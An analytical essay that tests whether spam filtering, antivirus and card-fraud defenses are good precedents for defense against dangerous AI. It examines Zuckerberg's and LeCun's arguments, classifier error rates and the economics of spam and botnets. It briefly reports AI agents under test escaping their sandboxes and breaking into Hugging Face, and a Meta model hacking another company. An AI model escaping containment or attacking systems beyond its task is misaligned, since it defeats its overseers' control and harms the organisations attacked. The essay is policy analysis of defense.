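# Spam filtering, antivirus and fraud detection as precedents for defense against dangerous AI

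## The argument from past defenses to future AI

Spam filters, antivirus programs and card-fraud systems automatically screen enormous numbers of messages, files or payments and block those that look harmful. A fairly small number of organizations, called *defenders* here, run most of these systems: large email providers, security companies, banks and card networks. The spammers, malware authors and card thieves they face are far more numerous and mostly work with little money. These attackers have persisted for decades, yet people still use email, computers and payment cards every day. *Containment* here means this outcome, in which some attacks succeed but total harm stays low enough for the protected activity to continue.

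Several prominent people in AI expect defense against dangerous AI to follow the same pattern. They argue that rich companies with good software contained many small criminals, so well-funded defenders with stronger AI will contain dangerous AI controlled by weaker actors. Dangerous AI here means systems that people use to break into computers, run scams or design weapons, as well as systems that do harm without being told to.

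This inference is central to a current policy dispute over open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that a developer who releases a model without controls can no longer do anything about its use (NDTV, *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*, 2026). That loss of control matters much less if defenders will stay ahead of attackers anyway. The computer scientist Yann LeCun accuses Amodei of hyping the dangers to get open models outlawed.

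### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Attackers are many and small. Each has little money and learns little beyond the results of his own attempts.
2. Defenders are few and rich, and they see far more data, because attacks on millions of customers pass through their systems.
3. Money and data buy better AI, so defenders have better AI than attackers.
4. Better AI contained spam, mass malware and card fraud.
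5. The people or systems behind dangerous AI will again be weaker than the defenders, so defenders with stronger AI will contain dangerous AI too.

Step 4 claims both that harm stayed low and that it stayed low *because* the defenders had better AI. Someone can accept the first claim and doubt the second. The meaning of "AI" also changes between steps. In steps 3 and 4 it mostly means a program that scores emails or payments, while in step 5 it means systems that can plan, write code and persuade people.

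### Zuckerberg's version

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has made the argument several times. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2024, he said Meta had sorted the harmful things people do on networks such as Facebook and Instagram into 18 or 19 categories and built AI systems to detect them. He said Meta fights misinformation by building AI that is smarter than the adversary's. In his account, people who post hate speech do not get better at it from year to year, so Meta's systems improve faster than they do. He said states that interfere in elections, by contrast, have advanced technology and change technique whenever Meta blocks one. He described that contest as an arms race that Meta was winning, at least for the moment.

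The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, pressed Zuckerberg on how widely available AI would stop somebody from causing mayhem with it. Zuckerberg drew on computer security, arguing that an attacker with a weaker AI will succeed less often against a system protected by a stronger one. But he also said, "I don't know that everything in the world is like that," and named bioweapons as something to watch.

Three months later, Zuckerberg made the comparison a general rule in his July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and institutions with more compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI) can check bad actors with less. He cited Meta's social networks as the precedent, saying that the company's stronger AI systems identify threats from less sophisticated actors, who often use smaller systems. He also wanted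 the letter to help keep power over AI from concentrating in a few companies, and Fortune (2025) quotes it mainly for that.

The fullest statement of the argument is Mark Zuckerberg's essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone* (August 10, 2026). Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, noted that it came out days after a Meta model had hacked another company. Zuckerberg writes that a free society lets people own tools that can do harm, but law enforcement and the military have more weapons and better intelligence. He argues that with AI, "the defenders will also have more compute", so they can get much more intelligence out of the same models, and in some cases they will also have better models.

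This version of premise 3 differs slightly from the one in the list above. The defender wins by running more of a model that the attacker can also run, so the advantage no longer depends on having a secret or superior model.

In a thought experiment, Zuckerberg argues that a single person with superhuman AI for cybersecurity could break into almost any system. If everybody had such AI, systems would get harder to break into because the AI would find and repair their holes. He does not expect this to happen on its own, and says society has to make sure that defenders keep the greater share of power and resources. For the near term, he proposes that AI companies lend engineers to the government to harden critical infrastructure, and give the government unfinished versions of new models so that repairs can start before the public release.

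Zuckerberg limits the argument's reach in two passages of the essay. He asks for humility about biological and chemical weapons because there are few precedents, and he suggests that such attacks have been rare perhaps because they offer less money than cybercrime. He also grants that a self-improving AI might learn to get a hundred times more intelligence from each gigawatt of power. A system with a fraction of the world's compute could then outweigh everyone else combined. He proposes that Meta and other companies build enough capacity that people still direct the large majority of machine intelligence.

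### LeCun's version

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist for seven years before he left to found a company. In Bloomberg's *AI ‘Part of the Answer’ to Fake News, Facebook Scientist Says* (2018), he called AI only part of the solution to extremist propaganda, fake accounts and hate speech. In TIME's *Yann LeCun* (2023), he said that automatic detection of hate speech on Facebook had been about 25% five years earlier, and that the share Facebook took down automatically in 2022 was 95%. He acknowledged errors in both directions and credited the improvement entirely to large multilingual language models, which do not need large amounts of training data for every dialect.

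LeCun extended the argument to AI as the attacker in an interview with TIME in early 2024. He described two strategies. One is to keep the technology secret and hope that bad people do not get it. The other, which he favored, is to open it up so that progress is fast and bad people always trail behind. He said that badly behaved AI, whether accidental or deliberate, would be taken down by smarter, good AI, as police and armies do with criminals and invaders. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open models. LeCun replied that plenty of Americans own very powerful weapons even though the police have the legal monopoly.

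In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, LeCun explicitly compared defense against dangerous AI to spam filtering. Fridman asked about an AI persuasive enough to serve as a weapon, and LeCun answered that it would never reach its target. Each person would have an AI assistant, at least as smart as the persuasive AI, that screened everything reaching them from the digital world and diverted manipulative messages the way a filter sends junk mail to the spam folder. He described the defense against AI that escapes control as "my smart AI police against your rogue AI," again using the police as his comparison.

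LeCun's argument assumes that AI will improve gradually, which Zuckerberg's leaves mostly implicit. LeCun expects many groups to make progress at once, with no system suddenly leaping far ahead of the rest, so that each advance meets a countermeasure in time. When Fridman brought up nuclear weapons, where it mattered a great deal who got there first, LeCun rejected the parallel because he expects no such leap in AI.

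### How a classifier works

The defenses in premise 4 depend heavily on *classifiers*, programs that score how likely a message, file or payment is to be harmful. Engineers usually train a classifier on labeled examples. They might collect a million old emails that users or analysts have marked as spam or legitimate, and represent each email's words, links and sender as numbers. The classifier uses adjustable weights to combine these numbers into a score between 0 and 1. The scores are useless at first, so a training algorithm compares each one with the email's label, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. The engineers then test the classifier on emails they kept out of the training, because good results on emails it was trained on are weak evidence that it will work on new ones.

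This is why data is so important to premise 2. A provider with a billion mailboxes sees a new trick early, and users label it by reporting the messages as spam. The provider can then retrain its filter before most customers encounter the trick, whereas the spammer learns only which of his own messages got through.

The defender picks a *threshold*, and the system blocks any item that scores above it. A *false positive* is a harmless item that the system blocks, and the *miss rate* is the share of attacks that get past. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false positives, and raising it does the reverse. Only a better classifier can reduce both at once. The extreme case is to block everything, which Facebook's technology chief described in IEEE Spectrum's *Facebook’s CTO Is at War With Bad Content* as the one certain way to stop people from posting bad things. Facebook (2021) explained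 that it kept a high threshold for automatic removal because a lower one would delete posts by people describing or condemning hate speech.

The harm from false positives depends on the *base rate*, the share of all items that are attacks. In an invented example, a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are fraudulent. Its classifier misses 10% of the frauds and wrongly blocks 1% of the honest payments. It therefore stops 900 frauds but also blocks 9,990 honest payments, about eleven for every fraud it stops.

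In general, with base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and a false positive rate *f* (the share of harmless items that the defense blocks), the share of blocked items that really are attacks is

*b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*].

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless *f* is tiny too. The bank can raise its threshold until it wrongly blocks only 0.05% of honest payments, but suppose that this pushes the miss rate to 40%:

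| Setting, per 1,000,000 payments | Frauds blocked | Frauds missed | Honest payments blocked | Share of blocked payments that are fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold, 0.1% fraud | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| High threshold, 0.1% fraud | 600 | 400 | about 500 | 55% |
| Low threshold, 50% fraud | 450,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

The last row has the same classifier and threshold as the first, and only the base rate differs. A filter for something as common as junk mail can therefore look excellent with an error rate that would make a filter for rare attacks unusable. The problem is worse at large scale. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the content on Facebook and Instagram at hundreds of billions of pieces, so wrongly blocking one piece in a thousand would mean hundreds of millions of mistakes. The defender of a busy service thus tends to set its threshold by how many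 false positives customers will tolerate, and that threshold determines the miss rate.

### Three meanings of success

When people say that a defense works, they may have any of three quantities in mind, and the argument tends to slide between them.

The most natural measure of a defense is the share of attacks blocked, which is 100% minus the miss rate. It is also the hardest to know, because the defender would have to count the attacks it failed to notice. Companies publish substitutes. LeCun's 95% looks much more like Meta's proactive rate than the share of attacks blocked. Meta's *Proactive rate* defines this as the percentage of the content the company acted on that it found before a user reported it. Suppose Facebook removes 100 hateful posts, 95 of which it found itself. The proactive rate is 95% whether five other hateful posts stay up or five thousand do. Facebook complained in 2021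 that people were misreading the number.

Harm can also be measured relative to the size of the activity, as in fraud losses per hundred dollars of card spending or junk messages per hundred in the inbox. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* uses a measure of this kind called prevalence, an estimate of the percentage of times that people see violating content, which Meta considers its most important metric. In 2021, Facebook announced that the prevalence of hate speech had fallen by almost half. Claims that a threat has been contained are claims about harm relative to activity. However, if an activity grows tenfold while the rate of harm halves, total harm still rises fivefold. An average is also a poor guide to the worst single case, which hardly matters for junk mail but might matter a great deal for a pathogen.

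Another measure of a defense is whether attacks remain profitable. If each attempt costs one cent and each success brings in $100, the attacker breaks even when one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. Suppose a defense blocks 99% of attempts. If one in 1,000 would otherwise have worked, only one in 100,000 now does, and the attacker loses money. If one in 50 would have worked, one in 5,000 still does, and the attacker makes a profit. This measure doesn't apply to an attacker who is not after money, which is the difference Zuckerberg pointed to between cybercrime and biological weapons.

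These numbers can support opposite conclusions about whether a single firm's defense got better or worse. According to the digital-rights group SMEX, Meta decided in January 2025 to keep removing the most serious violations on its own but to wait for user reports on lesser ones, in order to make fewer mistakes. Meta later reported that more than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. But its proactive detection of bullying and harassment fell by 20% over three quarters, according to Social Media Today, which concluded that users were seeing more of it.

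### What would count as evidence

Premises 1 to 3 can largely be tested by measurement. The useful figure is the *spending ratio*, which is defenders' spending divided by attackers' spending, or by attackers' earnings where their spending is unknown. A high ratio in the contained cases would support the argument. A crime whose attackers were large, organized and well supplied with data would weaken it.

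The causal half of premise 4, that better AI bought with more money contained the harm, can be tested by comparing cases. If it is true, harm should be low where the spending ratio is high, and should fall when defenders improve their classifiers. The argument would be weaker if a defender with the same money, data and engineers did well against one kind of attack and badly against another. Meta's record against fake accounts and scam advertising allows such a test at the company Zuckerberg cites as the precedent. The argument would also be weaker if harm dropped mainly after arrests, a new rule about who pays for fraud, or defenders gaining control of a *chokepoint* (a place, such as a mail server or payment network, that attacks must pass through), rather than after classifiers improved.

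History offers only limited evidence for premise 5, and the direct evidence is recent. The argument would be stronger if defenders' AI regularly stopped attacks by AI agents before they did damage, and if weaker actors stayed well behind the strongest systems. It would be weaker if cheap AI got past expensive defenses, or if the attacker was itself one of the strongest systems, since the defender would then have no lead to rely on. People already disagree about how to interpret such cases. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Zuckerberg's essay cites the aftermath as support for his position, because Hugging Face used widely available open models to patch its weaknesses. *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reports that LeCun blames the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments that should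 have held the agents, and calls the incident preventable. A critic could count the break-in against both men, because a rich developer with every reason to contain its own agents had failed to do so.

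## Email spam filtering

LeCun chose spam filtering as his model for defense against dangerous AI. It is also unusually well documented, partly because researchers have observed spammers' operations from the inside. Spam is advertising, often for counterfeit drugs or outright frauds, emailed in bulk to people who never asked for it. It exists because email costs almost nothing to send. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) put the cost of postal advertising at $250 to $1,000 per thousand recipients and the retail price of sending spam at under $80 per million. Paper junk mail needs a response from roughly 2% of recipients to break even, according to the campaign site Stop Junk Mail (2012), while for spam 0.0001% can be enough. A filter that stops nine messages in ten is therefore a nuisance to a spammer, who can send ten times as many.

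### Words, votes and accounts

The filters that became popular in the early 2000s judged a message by its words. They are called *Bayesian* because they use Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The filter counts how often each word occurs in known spam and in known legitimate mail, then computes

odds of spam = starting odds × (word 1's frequency in spam / its frequency in legitimate mail) × (the same ratio for word 2) × …

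In an invented example, half of all mail is spam, so the starting odds are 1 to 1. A message contains "pills", which is 50 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, "free", which is 8 times as common, and "meeting", which is a tenth as common. Multiplying the starting odds by these ratios gives 50 × 8 × 0.1 = 40 to 1, or a probability of about 98% that the message is spam. This treats the words as independent, which they aren't, but the method works well anyway. The programmer Paul Graham, whose 2002 essay *A Plan for Spam* popularized it, reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail. He tested it on his own mailbox, before spammers had much reason to adapt.

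Spammers adapted easily. A filter has no counts for a word it has never seen, so they wrote "VIagrA" and other misspellings. They padded messages with innocent words to lower the estimated odds that the messages were spam. When filters began to recognize the web addresses in spam, spammers used many addresses that all led to the same sales page. They also put the sales pitch in an image, which a word-counting filter cannot read. Filter makers responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers then speckled and distorted the images to make the text harder to extract.

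Large webmail providers could learn from millions of users' "spam" and "not spam" votes, which a filter on a single computer lacked. Spammers also attacked this system by opening their own accounts, sending spam to them, and using software to vote that it was legitimate. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012, quoted in a 2012 Conversable Economist blog post of the same name) reports that in four months of Yahoo data from 2009, users who had never voted "spam" cast 63% of all "not spam" votes. These false votes corrupted the labels from which the classifier learned, so collecting more votes did not necessarily improve the data. But Yahoo could notice the pattern only because it saw every voter's history, so its scale also helped to repair the damage.

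Providers then tried to keep spammers from opening and using accounts. In 2011, Yahoo Mail received about 2.5 million sign-ups a day. Its anti-spam team deactivated a quarter of the new accounts immediately for suspicious patterns, such as consecutively numbered names, and another quarter within a week for what they were sending. Providers also made new users solve CAPTCHAs, puzzles that people find easier than programs do. Spammers tried image-recognition software, and providers made the puzzles harder until many honest users struggled with them. Some spammers relayed the puzzles to pornography sites, where visitors solved them in exchange for a free picture. Others hired workers in low-wage countries. Conversable Economist reports that the advertised price for solving a thousand CAPTCHAs fell from nearly $10 in 2007 to $1 in 2009, when human labor added a tenth of a cent to the cost of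 an account.

### Servers, botnets and sender authentication

An email provider can also refuse a message without reading it. When the sender's computer connects to the provider's mail server, the server receives that computer's numerical internet address before any of the message's text. If the address is on a *blacklist* of known spam sources, the server refuses the mail. One such list, the Composite Blocking List, held between 4 and 6 million addresses at any time in 2008, according to Kanich and colleagues. Its operators collected them largely with spamtraps, which are email addresses that no real person uses, so any mail sent to them is almost certainly spam. Rao and Reiley report that blacklisting rejected 80% of the mail reaching Yahoo in 2011.

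Blacklists made it hard to send spam from a few rented servers, so spammers moved to *botnets*, networks of ordinary people's computers that a criminal controls through malware. Each infected machine has its own internet address, and most of these addresses are not on any blacklist at first. Content filters pushed spammers to rewrite their messages automatically. In the Storm botnet, which Kanich and colleagues studied, the controllers sent out a template and lists of substitute words, and each infected machine used them to generate a different message for every recipient. In 2008, Kanich and colleagues judged that this co-evolution of spam and defenses had changed how spammers worked without significantly changing the spam problem.

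Rustock, the largest botnet on record at the time, infected over a million computers and could send 30 billion messages a day. Microsoft, the drug company Pfizer, the security company FireEye and researchers at the University of Washington reverse-engineered its software to find the servers that controlled it. They then obtained court orders in the United States and the Netherlands and seized those servers in March 2011. Rao and Reiley write that the takedown coincided with a one-third drop in spam worldwide and a one-quarter drop in all email. They do not claim to have excluded other causes, but no single improvement in classifiers is known to have reduced the sending of spam as much.

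Rustock also shows that premise 1 of the argument fits spam poorly. That one botnet sent roughly a third of the world's spam. Rao and Reiley describe a market that began with scattered individuals running their own online stores and became an industry of specialized merchants, botnet operators and advertisers. These attackers were still much poorer than Microsoft, but they were organized, and their concentration made them easier to hurt.

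Sender authentication closes a different gap. Email's original design lets anyone write any address in the "from" line, so a spammer can pose as a bank. Three standards now limit this:

- SPF lets the owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, publish which servers may send its mail.
- DKIM adds a cryptographic signature that the receiving server can check against a key the owner has published.
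- DMARC lets the owner tell receivers what to do with mail that fails these checks, for example to reject it.

Spammers can still register and authenticate their own domains, but they can no longer use other people's reputations, and providers can penalize them for their own records. Google and Yahoo began requiring authentication from bulk senders in February 2024, and Microsoft did the same for its consumer mail service in May 2025. Unlike a small sender, a provider with a billion mailboxes can impose such a rule, because bulk senders need it to accept their mail.

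### Inside a spam campaign

Until 2008, nobody outside the spam business had good figures on how often spam produced a sale. Kanich and colleagues got them by infiltrating a botnet called Storm. It had three tiers: a few master servers issued commands, proxy machines relayed them, and worker machines sent the mail. The researchers infected eight machines under their own control, which Storm then used as proxies. As commands passed through, the researchers replaced the links in the spam with links to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. The experiment did not change who received spam or how much they received.

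One copied site, a pharmacy, let visitors fill a shopping cart but returned an error when they tried to check out. The researchers counted each such attempt as a sale, though they could not confirm that the buyer would have paid. Two other campaigns, disguised as a greeting card and an April Fool's joke, were meant to get people to install Storm itself. For these, the researchers supplied a harmless program that only reported that it had been run. They excluded automated visitors such as security companies' crawlers.

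| | Pharmacy | Greeting card | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages to be sent | 347.6 million | 83.7 million | 40.1 million |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Purchases or installations | 28 | 316 | 225 |
| Messages per purchase or installation | 12.4 million | 265,000 | 178,000 |

About three-quarters of the messages failed before any filter read their text, because a server refused them or the address didn't exist. Kanich and colleagues added their own test accounts to the mailing lists to see what happened to the rest. Fewer than 1 pharmacy message in 10,000 reached the inbox at either Gmail or Yahoo, and none did at Hotmail. A commercial filter at their university let through about 1 in 760. The researchers warn against ranking the services on one short campaign, and these figures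 don't give the miss rate for the internet as a whole.

Even so, the campaign made money. The researchers estimated that they had handled about 1.5% of Storm's traffic, and from that they extrapolated that the pharmacy campaign brought in about $7,000 a day, or $3.5 million over a year of continuous sending. They called the extrapolation dangerous, and it rested on only 28 sales. Schneier on Security's *The Economics of Spam* quotes the revenue estimate. Spam filters did extremely well by one measure from the previous section, the share of attacks blocked, but the attack still brought in revenue.

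### The spammer's break-even point

That revenue meant a profit only if the success rate exceeded the *break-even rate*, below which an attack costs more than it brings in. For example, a spammer who pays $30 for 5 million messages and nets $50 from each sale spends $6 per million messages, so he breaks even with one sale per 8.3 million messages (50/6 ≈ 8.3).

Storm's pharmacy campaign needed 12.4 million messages per sale. At $6 per million, each sale would have cost about $74, and this spammer would have lost money. If he paid only for messages that a mail server accepted, about 3 million per sale, each sale would have cost $18 and he would have made a good profit. At the retail price of up to $80 per million that Kanich and colleagues cite, a sale would have cost nearly $1,000, so renting Storm at that price to sell pills made no sense. Storm's own operators could still profit because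 running a botnet costs them much less than the retail price, as MIT CSAIL's lecture notes *The economics of spam* point out.

Spam was thus close enough to breaking even that fairly small changes in cost could matter. Schneier on Security's *Combating Spam* (2005) says that if filters catch 99% of spam, sending it becomes 100 times more expensive. The same calculation applies to anything else that raises the sender's costs or lowers the income per sale, including measures that don't involve classifiers.

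Spammers had the fewest alternatives when it came to payment processing. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko and colleagues (2011) traced the whole business behind spam advertising. They gathered three months of spam, followed its links, and recorded who had registered the web addresses and who hosted the sites. They then placed more than 100 orders to learn which banks took the money. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. A spammer can replace a blocked web address in minutes for a few dollars, but a merchant who loses a bank must find another one willing to process card payments for counterfeit drugs. Rao and Reiley therefore recommend putting pressure on these banks. They are less enthusiastic about a proposal to make senders pay for recipients' attention, because spammers would hijack accounts to collect the money.

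Spam may also have lost advertisers to cheaper legal advertising. *Why email spam is on the decline* (Mitchell, 2013) reports an estimate by the security company Kaspersky that a click cost an advertiser $4.45 through spam and $0.10 through a Facebook ad. The Storm data make the spam figure plausible, since 347.6 million messages at $80 per million produced 10,522 visits, or $2.64 a visit. Filters helped make spam clicks expensive, but fewer advertisers would have had a reason to leave without a cheap legal alternative.

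### How much of the success was machine learning

The blacklist stopped most of the spam, though it was much simpler than a learned model of spam's content. Suppose 1,000 spam messages are sent to Yahoo in 2011 and the blacklist refuses 800. If 12 reach an inbox, the later filters have caught 188 of the remaining 200.

The two defenses can also be compared by how much they raise a spammer's cost per delivered message. The blacklist forces him to send 5 times as many messages for each one that gets past it. The classifiers then let through 12 in 200, which multiplies his costs again, by about 17. By this measure the classifiers did more than the blacklist. Without them, a fifth of all spam would have reached users, enough to make an inbox close to useless. The figure of 12 is Rao and Reiley's rough guess, and if the true number was lower, the classifiers contributed even more.

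Machine learning filters have also kept improving as spammers tried to evade them. In 2023, Google described RETVec, a new method that Gmail uses to turn text into numbers. RETVec tolerates the kinds of misspellings and odd characters that defeated word-counting filters twenty years earlier. Google said it raised spam detection by 38% and cut false positives by 19%. These are Google's own measurements, but they support the claim that better AI reduced harm.

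Two conditions made the classifiers' job easier. The first was the high base rate of spam. Motherboard's *Spam Is Dead, Long Live Spam* cites an industry group that classed 88% to 90% of email as abusive in the early 2010s. About 900 of every 1,000 messages were therefore spam, and a filter that wrongly blocked 1% of the legitimate ones made one mistake. At the same error rate, a bank looking for one fraud in a thousand payments would wrongly block about ten. The second condition is that each mistake does little harm, because a user can retrieve a message from the spam folder. These small harms still add up. Motherboard's reporter found that over half of his own spam folder was legitimate, mostly advertisements for daily deals, and cites a security-industry claim that such errors cost American businesses $10 billion in productivity, though he regards figures from that industry as suspect.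 His folder is weaker evidence of filter error than it seems, because the server had presumably refused most of the real spam before it could get there.

Every layer of the defense benefited from scale. A large provider sees more votes and sign-ups, and it can spread the cost of an anti-spam team over more users. Reiley and Rao (2012) argue in *The Economics of Spam*, the working-paper version of the article, that these economies of scale helped to concentrate email in a few companies. The share of webmail held by the three largest providers rose from 55% to nearly 85%. In *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), a post on Digitopoly, the economist Joshua Gans adds that Yahoo, Microsoft and Google gained customers because their filters were good. He infers that neither they nor the security companies had much reason to want spam eliminated. As rich companies contained spam, control over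 email became more concentrated. This is a problem for Zuckerberg's argument, which uses the same kind of defense as a case against concentrated power over AI.

### What the defense cost

By Rao and Reiley's figures, American firms spent about $6 billion a year on anti-spam technology, and spammers and their merchants took in about $200 million worldwide. Defenders therefore spent roughly $30 for each dollar that attackers earned. According to Gans and to Hern (2012), in *The economics of spam*, the text of Rao and Reiley's article puts the revenue nearer $300 million, which makes the ratio 20 to 1. Counting spending by defenders outside the United States would raise the ratio.

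A ratio this high fits the argument that rich defenders win, but much of the money did not pay for intelligence. The $6 billion includes extra servers and the labor of installing and maintaining filters. The article says that spam makes firms need more than five times the server capacity they otherwise would. Gans calls the estimate a guess and notes that it roughly equals the annual revenue of the security company Symantec. The ratio may also show how badly the economics favored spammers, who could impose $30 of costs for every dollar their business was worth.

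Rao and Reiley also compare spam's total cost to society with its revenue, and reach their best-known figure, a ratio of 100 to 1. This figure needs correction. Most of the cost is users' time. Stop Junk Mail reconstructs that part of the estimate from 90 billion spam messages a day, 1.2% of which reach an inbox, with each taking five seconds to delete and time valued at $25 an hour. This gives about $13.7 billion a year. Technology adds $6.5 billion, for a total of about $20 billion.

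This result depends heavily on the share of messages that reaches an inbox. A manuscript of the article calculates that share from 700,000 messages out of 382 million and gives it as 1.8%, but the correct figure is 0.18%. The published article drops this calculation and uses 1.2%, which it calls an educated guess. That is still almost seven times what the manuscript's numbers support. Kanich and colleagues, whose experiment was the best evidence available, said they could not estimate the overall share, and the inbox rates in their test accounts were even lower.

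On those numbers, the published ratio of 100 to 1 is still far too high. Correcting the manuscript's division cuts the cost to users from about $14 billion to $1.4 billion. Adding $6 billion to $6.5 billion for technology brings the total to between $7.4 billion and $7.9 billion, or 37 to 40 times spam revenue. Replacing 1.2% with 0.18% in the published calculation gives a slightly higher ratio, up to 43 to 1. The calculation also applies an American wage to the deletion of every spam message in the world, and assumes that each deletion takes five seconds, while Gans thinks it takes one. Changing these assumptions can't push the ratio much below 30 to 1 if the technology estimate holds, because users' time would then be a small part of the cost.

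The article also estimates that without the defense, users would receive 100 times as much spam, at a nominal cost of over $1 trillion, though Rao and Reiley say that people would give up on email long before that. Gans therefore sees the $8 billion to $20 billion a year as the price of letting strangers write to one another. By contrast, Scientific American introduced an excerpt from Brunton's *Spam*, a history of the subject, with a reference to scientists fighting "a constantly losing battle". That description fits if success means eliminating spam, but the defenders did succeed in containing it.

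### Spam in 2025 and 2026

Kaspersky classified about 45% of the world's email in 2025 as spam. This is roughly half the share that the industry group reported in the early 2010s, though the two counts use different methods and samples of mail. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, nearly 15 billion messages a day. If both numbers are right, up to about 15 million unwanted messages still get through daily, though every miss rate, including Google's, is an estimate.

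Spammers have begun to use AI to write their messages. In 2025, the security company Barracuda and researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago published a study of malicious and unsolicited email from February 2022 to April 2025. They trained a detector on the assumption that people wrote nearly all email before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By April 2025, the detector classified 51% of spam as AI-written, compared with 14% of emails in which a criminal impersonates an executive or supplier to obtain a payment. The AI-written messages were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors. The sample included only email that Barracuda's products had flagged, so the study doesn't measure how much AI-written spam got past them.

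Inboxes have, unsurprisingly, remained usable since spammers began using AI. AI makes text easy to write and vary, but the Storm botnet was already producing a different message for every recipient in 2008. An AI-written message still has to come from an internet address that is not on a blacklist, pass authentication at a large provider and lead to someone who can take a card payment. Better writing could raise the response rate, and a spammer who doubles it can make as much money with twice as many messages blocked for each one that arrives. The larger worry is phishing that AI tailors to each victim, because a criminal who expects thousands of dollars from one success needs far fewer messages, and a small campaign gives filters much less data to learn from.

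## Antivirus software

A spam filter can read a whole message before scoring it, but an antivirus program has to judge what a file will do when it runs. It looks for *malware*, which includes viruses that copy themselves into other programs, worms that spread between computers on their own, and programs that steal passwords or add a machine to a botnet. Its false positives also do more damage than a spam filter's, since wrongly deleting a system file can stop a computer from starting.

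### From signatures to the cloud

The oldest method looks for a *signature*, a sequence of bytes that appears in a known piece of malware and not in harmless programs. Fred Cohen's *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) gives a small example. His virus wrote 1234567 on the first line of every program it infected, and his defense refused to run any program that began with that number. He pointed out that a virus that wrote 123456 instead would get through. Commercial signatures are longer and harder to guess, but an analyst still needs a copy of the malware to write one.

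Virus authors responded with programs that altered their own code. Cohen had already sketched a virus that inserted random, useless statements each time it copied itself, so its copies looked different but did the same thing. Vendors added *heuristics*, rules of thumb that flag suspicious features, such as code that modifies other programs. These rules could catch a virus that no analyst had seen, but they also produced more false positives. Virus authors then compressed or encrypted their malware to hide its features until it ran.

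Vendors therefore began to monitor what programs did while running. Their software might stop a program that started to encrypt hundreds of documents, whatever its code looked like. It could also run a suspicious file in a sandbox, where it could do no harm. Malware authors adapted again by writing programs that check for signs of a sandbox and do nothing harmful inside one, or that wait until the test is over.

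Vendors next moved part of the work to their own servers, usually called the cloud. The program on the customer's computer reports unfamiliar files, and the vendor trains classifiers on reports from all its customers. These reports can come from a very large number of computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts 8.5 million devices at less than 1% of all Windows machines, which implies more than 850 million, and Windows comes with Microsoft's antivirus program. A file that appears on only three of those machines is suspicious for its rarity alone, which no single computer could detect. Cloud classifiers are also harder for attackers to study because attackers never have a copy to take apart.

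Today's products combine these methods. Vendors keep the details secret, but *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio et al., 2026) infers a typical sequence from public descriptions. The product first checks each file against signatures, which takes hundredths of a second, and against an *allowlist* of files known to be harmless. A classifier then examines each remaining file in a fraction of a second, without running it. Files that it cannot score with confidence run in a sandbox, where a second classifier analyzes their behavior for several seconds.

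Running the stages in this order saves a lot of computing. Suppose a vendor receives a million files, and the stages take 0.01, 0.1 and 5 seconds per file. Running every file in the sandbox would take 5 million seconds, or 58 days on one machine. If the first stage settles 900,000 files and the second settles 95,000 of the rest, all three stages together take 45,000 seconds, or 12.5 hours. But the order also helps attackers, because malware that the second stage confidently scores as harmless never reaches the sandbox, so its author has to fool only the faster classifier.

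### Why no detector can be perfect

Cohen also proved that no program can detect every virus without error. Suppose a perfect detector, *D*, exists. Given any program, *D* always finishes, and it outputs "virus" if the program would infect other programs and "not a virus" if it would not. A virus author who has *D* can write a program, *CV*, that runs *D* on *CV*'s own code, infects another program if the output is "not a virus", and otherwise does nothing.

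If *D* outputs "virus", *CV* does nothing, so *D* was wrong. If *D* outputs "not a virus", *CV* infects another program, so *D* was wrong again. A perfect detector therefore cannot exist. The proof doesn't depend on how *D* works, so it applies to a superintelligent program as much as to a list of signatures.

The proof that perfect virus detection is impossible matters much less in practice than it might seem. As Evans explains in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, the proof shows only that every detector that always gives an answer must be wrong about some program. It doesn't show that the detector is often wrong about the programs people receive. A defender can also choose which kind of error to risk more. For example, a company that lets its staff run only programs on an allowlist accepts many false positives to miss very few viruses.

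Cohen thought that for any particular virus there was a scheme that could detect it, but that no scheme could catch every virus. Theorists later qualified the first claim by showing that for some viruses, even a detector built for that virus alone must make mistakes. Cohen expected attackers and defenders to coexist, with each virus able to harm only part of a system. He suggested that defenders accept some false positives and misses to catch most viruses, the same tradeoff involved in setting any classifier's threshold. He also warned that an attacker who knows the threshold can keep a virus just below it.

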